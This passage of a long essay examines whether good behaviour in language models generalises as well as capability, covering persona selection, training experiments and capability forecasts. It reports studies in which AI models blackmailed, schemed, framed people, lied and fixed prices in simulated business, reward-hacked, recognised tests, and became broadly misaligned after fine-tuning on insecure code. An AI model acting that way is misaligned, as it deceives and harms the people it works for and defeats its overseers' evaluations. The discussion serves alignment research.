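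The book's companion website does offer some data. Its page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* concedes that current systems are helpful to most users most of the time. A system that deeply wanted to help and one with stranger motives would both behave that way in ordinary conditions, so the page recommends looking at unusual ones, and gives blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 as examples. Such cases are evidence that good behaviour does not always carry over. They are much weaker evidence for a stable alien aim that greater capability would reveal, because a system with a loose mixture of learned habits, some of them bad, would also misbehave in unusual conditions.

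## The view that good behaviour will carry over

Rejecting counting arguments removes one reason to expect unintended aims, but optimists also need a reason to expect good ones. Many begin by noting that language models learn about honesty, cruelty and consent from the same text as chemistry, and can discuss all of these long before they can design a drug or run a company.

Pessimists say that capabilities generalise further than alignment. The researcher Beren Millidge argues the reverse in his essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they usually build a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well with it. Millidge cites a conjecture that the reward model generalises better than the chatbot does. He also points out that the reward model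 is often just a small component on top of the main network, and that developers put little effort into training it. This suggests that the main network already contains most of what is needed to tell good answers from bad.

He also argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know very well when things are not going how they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging. A system that can't tell whether an outcome would be good can treat it as bad and usually lose little, whereas a system that doesn't know how to achieve something has to explore. Steven Byrnes, who is less optimistic, sums up the appeal of this view by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. So people can give an AI system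 preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do.

Millidge's further claim that people rarely mistake bad situations for good ones is harder to accept, because many political movements have sincerely pursued terrible outcomes. Judging an outcome is also easy mainly when someone has already described it. Deciding whether a 50,000-line program will lead to a good result requires working out what the program will do, which is much closer to a capability.

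The main reply is that good judgement need not lead to good conduct. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that AI systems probably won't be confused about what their supervisors want, but argues that the bias towards simplicity helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". As Shah's example of manipulation showed, having a concept doesn't settle how a system will use it. Millidge says that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts. He adds that a chatbot trained hard against a reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, especially if the chatbot is more powerful, as it usually is.

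Another argument for optimism is that models can learn good conduct by imitating people. Most of what a language model can do comes from predicting what people wrote, and people's choices show restraint as well as skill. A model that imitates how accountants handle invoices will learn the habit of paying the supplier along with the arithmetic. Developers then get some alignment without training for it separately. But imitation alone can't take a system far beyond human ability, and the training that does may not provide any human restraint to copy.

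### How one example affects another

Imitating good choices would be little use in novel situations if each lesson applied only to the case that taught it. The neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool for studying how training changes a network, gives a simple account of how lessons spread. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, and let $\theta$ stand for all its adjustable values. After one small training step on example $x$, the output on a different input $x'$ changes by approximately

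$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}, \qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step and $L$ is the error on the training example. The kernel $K$ measures how much the two outputs depend on the same adjustable values in the same way. If $K$ is large and positive, training on $x$ pushes the output on $x'$ in the same direction as the output on $x$. If it is zero, training on $x$ does not change the output on $x'$, and if it is negative, the two outputs move in opposite directions. When training changes only the network's last layer, $K$ is the dot product of the network's internal representations of the two inputs, so how training on one input affects the other's output depends on how similarly the network represents them.

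A simplified version of the invoice system shows why this matters. Suppose the network represents each invoice by two numbers, one for the debt to the supplier and one for whether a person is checking. Developers set the last layer's weights to zero, then train only that layer on a single checked invoice until the output is 1, meaning "pay the supplier". They then try an unchecked invoice, for which the second number is 0.

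| What the network represents more strongly | Checked invoice | Unchecked invoice | Output when checked | Output when unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debt | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| The checking | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |

Training succeeds completely in all three cases, but the lesson carries over almost fully in the first and hardly at all in the last. So the mechanism makes good generalisation more likely when the network represents a new situation as another instance of something it has learned to handle well. Pre-training on human writing, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, should help, because people mostly write about theft as theft whether or not anyone is watching. But they also write a lot about people who behave differently when unobserved, and a network that represents this difference strongly is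 closer to the last case.

The same mechanism spreads bad lessons as readily as good ones. The kernel also describes the effect of only one small training step. It stays nearly constant during training only in idealised, extremely wide networks. In real networks the representations change, and so do the similarities between situations. Researchers can estimate the kernel for situations they can write down, but not for ones nobody has thought of.

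### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a more specific account of which behaviours go together in a language model. These behaviours are roughly the ones that the same sort of person would show. The three work at Anthropic and say that others had the idea before them. On their account, a model first learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself, the model has to track what each of them knows and wants. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant.

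On this account, training a model to respond to $x$ with $y$ should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way, in other situations as well. For instance, developers may want a model to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it doesn't know what its instructions are should make it more willing to lie about other things, while training it to say that it can't share them should not have that effect.

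In its strictest form, the account treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking, so that the weight on a character $c$ changes according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x,y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x,c).$$

In an invented example, a model initially gives 90% weight to a sincerely helpful character, 9% to a flatterer and 1% to a pretender who acts helpful while waiting for an opportunity. Developers train it on three answers that give users unwelcome news. If the sincere character and the pretender would each give such an answer 80% of the time and the flatterer only 10%, the weights become about 98.9%, 0.02% and 1.1%. The flatterer has almost disappeared, but the sincere character is still 90 times as likely as the pretender, because both were equally likely to give those answers. Marks and colleagues think this strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence. But if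 it is even roughly right, much depends on which characters appeared in the model's pre-training data.

Some of those characters are poor models for an assistant. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal it must not reveal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful professional people.

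A human-like character is not necessarily a good one. Given the task of running a simulated business for maximum profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as plenty of human characters would. The account predicts that dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and Marks and colleagues hope this will make such behaviour easier to look for inside the network.

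They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character it simulates. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that is useful. Studying the Assistant could then never show what the network would do with real power. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even though none of the characters has that aim.

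One experiment shows how hard these possibilities are to tell apart. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which the model tends to prefer, and a script for poisoning a city's water. When continuing the user's text, the model gave 88% probability to the result that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training typically split its probability about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's, which is hard to explain on the simplest simulator view. But Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this do much to decide between the possibilities.

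### Evidence that good training spreads

If training changes a model's general character, developers shouldn't have to teach good behaviour separately in every situation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used a language model to generate difficult but realistic conversations covering 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. They then trained one model on a mix of ordinary reinforcement-learning data (95%) and these conversations (5%), in which they rewarded it for showing the relevant trait. A second model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The first did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically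 significant.

In a more demanding version, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its honesty score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still leaves a lot of cheating.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the original mixture of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits had improved seven. So the gains depended on what the researchers rewarded, not just on the conversations. Greater caution explains some of the results, because the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when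 the researchers counted only questions both models answered.

These results are good evidence that positive training can spread between subjects, but weaker evidence for a single underlying good character. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of 0.107, which is small but above what chance would produce. The average gain was also smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used data from real users. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to recognise tests.

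What training examples teach can matter more than how closely they resemble the target situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where a model can pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of about 85 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).

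They then matched that best result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Good behaviour carried over from advising people to acting alone, but the result depended on the quality of the advice. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character the company wants Claude to have. When they skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training.

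The same work includes two cases where good behaviour didn't carry over. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the Claude 4 models' blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which had been enough for chatbots but not for systems that use tools and act on their own. Anthropic later trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. Its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods.

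Developers can also try to change the characters a model learns by adding documents to its earlier training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on text that only discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring could raise or lower that tendency. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for about 1% of the text. They then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The added documents cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the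 model trained on the extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success with documents from the same collection. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on them, after its pre-training and before it learned to reason at length. They trained another copy on documents about AIs behaving badly and gave a third copy neither set. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three differed in the expected order. On most tests with free conversation, the "good AI" and "bad AI" copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, all three had about the same average scores. The documents had less effect on tests that were less like the training material, as the kernel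 account would suggest. A wholesale change of character should also have affected behaviour in the conversations and tasks.

OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and used far less text than Tice and colleagues. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues did find an effect on action. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of their document training lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The difference in results might come from the documents, the amount of text or the later training, and nobody has separated their effects.

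It is also unclear how long such lessons last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small open model on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion for animals with good results. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers, and it also showed more compassion for humans. Its advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers.

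### Two questions about what carries over

The models in all these experiments were first trained on a large amount of human writing. The human pattern might weaken if developers put much more training into long tasks and reward only the result. Networks can master chess and Go by reinforcement learning without any human examples, so a system can become goal-directed without simulating a character. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. But they also expect that scaling up post-training will create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character. In the discussion of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised the prospect of reinforcement learning using more computing power than pre-training. Post-training grew substantially during 2025,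 and Marks and colleagues had not found their account less reliable over that period, though this was an impression from working closely with the models rather than a measurement.

Byrnes argues that the two slogans about what "generalises further" address different questions. Optimists ask how widely a motive can guide a system that robustly has it, and he agrees that it can do so very widely. Pessimists ask whether the motive will stay robust while the system keeps changing its own ideas and options. He has in mind systems that can generate ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest indefinitely. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will similarly come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. A system that learns this way produces its own distribution shift, and its developers can't prepare examples of ideas that nobody has had yet.

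He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, and replaces it with a story about an intelligent designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago. Ev represents the programmers, and a human lifetime represents a training run. She gave people a taste for sweet food so that they would eat fruit, and curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings. When she comes back, they are eating ice cream and exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. These behaviours all grew out of drives she had tested, but she would have struggled to predict them from how people behaved when she left.

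Optimists can reply that Ev had only crude signals such as sweetness to work with, while AI developers can aim training at concepts the model already has. A motive built on a broad concept like honesty should hold up better than a taste for sugar. Developers can also keep supervising their systems, which Ev did not do. Byrnes takes both points seriously, but he doubts that supervision will stay as close once systems do most of the thinking themselves, and he knows of no precedent for fixing a learned concept as a permanent goal. He leans towards pessimism without much confidence.

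In 2025, Byrnes thought that public models did no significant open-ended learning of this kind, so their good behaviour could not settle the pessimists' question. The experiments on positive training also mostly address the optimists' question, since they test a model in new situations without letting it develop new ideas over months of independent work. Tests that allowed this would be more informative, and they should become easier to run as systems work alone for longer.

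Byrnes has another worry, which would remain even if obedience carried over perfectly. Governments choose to fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI system that faithfully learned what people want would help with that research. If people would rather have a system that questions such choices, it would need a standard of what is good other than human preferences, so the case for optimism based on learning those preferences would no longer apply.

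## Why capability trends are easier to extend than behaviour

People who disagree about whether good behaviour will carry over to new situations mostly agree that AI systems will become much more capable. Forecasters have years of capability scores from past models and can extend the trend to estimate next year's scores. Nobody has a similar record for predicting what a system will do when it first gets a real opportunity to take control of something important.

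### Loss, indices and task lengths

The most basic measurement is pre-training loss, which shows how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss there is $-\ln p$, and the overall loss is the average over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

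Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, following formulas called scaling laws. A developer can fit one to a series of small training runs and estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use the measure to help set limits on development. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to his OpenAI counterpart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training.

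The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported these figures from the two companies' charts. The last column is Anthropic's version of a combined capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
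| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

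Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100% on it, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index to allow wider comparisons. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating a model's general ability to its expected score, and it estimates all the models' abilities and all the benchmarks' difficulties together. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year.

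The third measure is the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents try them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR uses each agent's results to fit a curve giving its chance of success on a task of any length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Task length here means the time skilled people take, as a measure of how hard the task is for them, and agents usually finish several times faster.

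The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). To extend that trend, a forecaster needs only a starting value $H_0$ at time $t_0$ and a doubling time $d$:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{(t-t_0)/d}.$$

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. For the end of 2026, thirteen months later, the formula gives $5 \times 2^{13/7}$, or about 18 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she used this trend in January 2026 but raised her forecast to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The formula gives 6.4 hours for that date. Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too low, although the estimate's 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, still included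 the 6.4 hours given by the old trend.

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

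### Why these lines can be extended

Extending a capability trend depends on having a common scale. METR's scale is how long tasks take people, and it works because tasks have a rough order of difficulty, so an agent that can do eight-hour tasks can usually do one-hour tasks too. The order is far from perfect. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. But the order is good enough to summarise an agent's ability with one number.

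Forecasters also have many models to place on the scale, so they can test rival forecasts against results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability measures and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

The trends also continue because companies work to continue them. When a model is bad at programming, customers complain or leave, and its developers collect more data or change the training until its successor does better. A capability forecast is therefore partly a forecast of what well-funded companies will achieve when they try to raise the number being forecast, or something close to it. Kaplan's post makes a related point, according to 机器之心. Nobody buys a model for its loss, so a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. To look weaker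 on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Forecasts of behaviour in novel situations lack most of these advantages. Suppose the company with the AI invoice system builds ten generations of it and records the percentage of checked invoices each generation pays correctly. The result is a flat line at 100%, and it would be the same whether every generation had learned to pay all suppliers or to divert large payments that nobody checks. We can use the line to predict that the eleventh generation will also pay checked invoices, but even ten more generations of the same data wouldn't help us predict what it will do with unchecked ones.

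Behaviour also lacks a clear scale. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a fixed set of scenarios, but the count depends on which scenarios they chose. Nobody has shown that refusing a small temptation is related to refusing a large one the way doing one-hour tasks is related to doing eight-hour tasks. Researchers also have no data on how models behave when they have a real opportunity to seize control.

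Developers try hard to reduce misbehaviour, but they can train only against the misbehaviour they notice, and a situation stops being novel once they train on it. For example, a chart of Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate would have shown a steep improvement that was real but narrow.

When a capability forecast fails, the ability usually arrives earlier or later than expected, but someone who is wrong about which rule a system has learned may find it doing the opposite of what they predicted.

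### From 100 minutes to 1,000

In 2021 Ngo and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed how much one can predict by extending a trend in what AI systems do. In one scenario from Christiano's earlier essay on how AI might go badly, people get what they can measure. Trial and error can produce systems that raise profits or reported satisfaction, because people can check the results and keep the systems that do best, but it can't as easily produce systems that pursue aims nobody can check. In this scenario, as AI systems do more of the work of steering society, measurable aims are increasingly pursued at the expense of what people really want.

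Ngo thought this scenario underestimated the systems in it. They would understand the world in detail, so they wouldn't need trial and error to work out what they were doing. Developers would probably train them to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and the systems would then apply that reasoning to tasks whose results take years to appear. He saw little reason for the systems to be strongly biased towards easily measured goals on these long tasks. He noted that people who enter an unfamiliar field and get instructions in words soon learn its sophisticated concepts and can pursue goals defined in terms of them.

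Christiano replied by asking whether Ngo saw little reason to expect good predictions over 1,000 minutes from a system that made good predictions over 1, 10 and 100 minutes. He also asked whether there was little reason to think that a system that learned to get high rewards in a wide range of simulated environments would try to get high rewards in the real world. He called these wide-open empirical questions, but said that many people in machine learning expected this kind of generalisation to work. He expected systems to plan over longer periods than they had practised, and thought that many of them would pursue long-term goals closely related to their short-term ones. If people had trained them on easily measured goals, the long-term versions would be undesirable too.

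He agreed with Ngo that systems might instead generalise well, from the measurable task to what people would want after careful reflection, and said this was one way to solve the alignment problem. But he thought it "completely unclear" whether success over longer horizons implied success in moving from measurable tasks to unmeasurable ones.

An AI's capability can extend beyond its training without showing how it will behave in every new case. Suppose a company trains an AI financial adviser on ratings that clients give after a day, a week and a month. Two rules fit the training data, "give the advice that clients will rate highly" and "give the advice that is best for clients". If the adviser is just as good at earning high ratings after a year, its capability has generalised to a horizon twelve times as long as any in its training. This doesn't show which rule it learned, because both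 lead to high ratings as long as clients can recognise good advice. The rules differ when a client will never discover that a pension plan was a poor choice.

Success is also defined the same way for predictions over 1,000 minutes as for predictions over 100, and anyone can check the longer predictions by waiting 17 hours, but waiting doesn't let people score aims they can't measure. Christiano mentioned that training a model to predict its own judgement a minute later is one way to reach longer horizons, because many short predictions link up into a long one. But if the final judgement is about ratings, so are all the earlier predictions in the chain.

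Christiano thought that techniques for getting systems to pursue hard-to-measure aims would most likely succeed, and his essay described what would happen if they didn't. He took no position on whether systems would pursue the measured objective, unrelated values that arose during training, or a mixture. Ngo's comparison with people gives some reason for hope, especially now that language models understand instructions well. But the comparison is about what a system can understand, and Christiano's doubt was about what it would be motivated to do.

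A version of this question now comes up for capability too. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but Newsroom America reports that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Without a reliable score, it is hard to tell whether the models lacked the ability or had learned to aim at something slightly different.

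### Where capability forecasts fail

Capability trends can bend suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Over the nine months to November, the first line implies a fall of about 0.017 and the second about 0.12. Some of the bend could be an artefact, because OpenAI measured the loss on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible.

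The trend on the index has also departed from a straight line. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months earlier than the line predicted, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but was uncertain about the cause.

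Loss also leaves out a lot of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we would not know which abilities a model would have. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

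In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identify one reason why scores on particular tests are harder to forecast. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones, so its score also depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the correct option 30% and the most probable wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model's loss on the correct option is lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.20, but it gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, and those probabilities fluctuate. Schaeffer and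 colleagues think researchers might find scaling laws for wrong answers too, which would make the scores more predictable.

Extrapolation also gives little help with abilities that models don't yet have. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later. Erdil recommends extending trends for tasks that AI can already do a little, and reasoning from first principles about the rest. For example, the human brain shows that about $10^{15}$ operations a second are enough for any mental task people can do, given the right learning algorithm. First-principles reasoning is harder to apply to behaviour. The brain proves that a physical system can do mathematics, but because capable people can be kind or cruel, it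 doesn't settle which an AI system will be.

Other doubts concern the measurements. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Critics of capability indices add that equal steps on the scale are only assumed to represent equal gains in capability. They also argue that the 2024 acceleration, which appeared in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons, could come from a flaw the two measures share.

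Capability forecasts also rely on generalisation, because they use scores on test tasks to predict performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That is a very large error for anyone predicting when AI will do a researcher's job. Companies could discover it by watching their systems at work and comparing the results with the forecast, but they can't check a forecast about an attempted takeover as easily.

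Behaviour is harder to forecast than capability, but the difference is one of degree. Broad averages such as loss are the easiest to forecast, scores on particular tests are harder, and performance on new kinds of work is harder still. Forecasting behaviour in novel situations involves all of these difficulties, and there is usually no later measurement to correct the forecast.

### Switching between checkpoints

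A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in the rule a model follows. Wen, Wu and colleagues tracked this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using published checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) from two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. In one test, they show a model solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then ask for 68 − 60. The model will answer 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the arithmetic. Both rules fit the examples, so the test is a small version of the riddle of induction.

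The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 got 81% of such questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval added less than 1% to the training so far. The models' accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout, so a developer who watched only those would have missed these swings. Repeated training runs had already shown that copies of a model with equal scores can follow different rules, and here the rule changed twice within a single run.

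Wen and colleagues tested some more mundane explanations for the swings between checkpoints. One further training step barely changed a checkpoint's answers, even when the step was large, so the swings were not just noise from individual updates. Averaging five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. They attribute the swings to competition between shallow and general mechanisms in a network of limited size, where the most recent training data determines which kind prevails. Larger models were more stable on easy tests but switched in the same way on harder ones.

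The switching also affected emergent misalignment, which is closer to a propensity. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints this way and found that the strength of the effect jumped up and down depending on the starting checkpoint.

The researchers could predict some of this from simple tests. They picked one checkpoint that did well across the tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same post-training, including a little safety data. Despite less training, the first was much better at resisting an attack in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. But results on one test were often a poor guide to results on another. Checkpoints that followed the examples when judging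 the sentiment of a text were hardly more likely to do so when judging its topic, with a correlation below 0.1. These correlations were higher in larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters and the tests were deliberately simple.

### Do misbehaviour scores form a trend?

Developers could try to make behaviour as easy to track as capability by giving every new model the same misbehaviour test. If the scores changed steadily from one release to the next, forecasters would at least have a trend to extend.

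Kaplan's post includes scores from an automated alignment audit, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 gives them as 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fall as the underlying pre-trained models get larger and stronger. Kaplan sees this as preliminary evidence that stronger pre-trained models generalise better from alignment training, and says several generations of Claude have given the same impression. Optimists would need a regularity like this to establish a scaling law for good behaviour.

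But the four models went through post-training in the same batch, so they show how the score varies with the underlying model when later training is similar, not how it changes across successive releases. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.006 and the audit score by 0.12. At that rate, Anthropic's unreleased November model, whose loss is another 0.012 lower, would score about 2.43. This forecast rests on only two models, which are too few to show whether the rate is constant.

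Later training could also break the pattern. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify misaligned behaviour if even one of them has a badly designed reward. He links some recently reported alignment incidents to flawed environments. Such a mistake could make a release behave worse than the last even if its pre-trained model were stronger, and no one could predict this from the loss curve.

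Fable 5.2 had the best audit score of the four, but it also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects such awareness to increase further as loss falls, and the main current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. When METR's tasks became too easy for models, METR could add longer ones with known answers. But if later Claude models continue to score better on the audit, they may be behaving better or recognising the audit more often, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

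## How well the effects of training can be predicted today

Developers audit models after training them, but it would be safer and cheaper to know beforehand what a training run will do. Much of the research on that question began with an accident, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying how well language models can describe themselves. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. None of the examples mentions the flaw.

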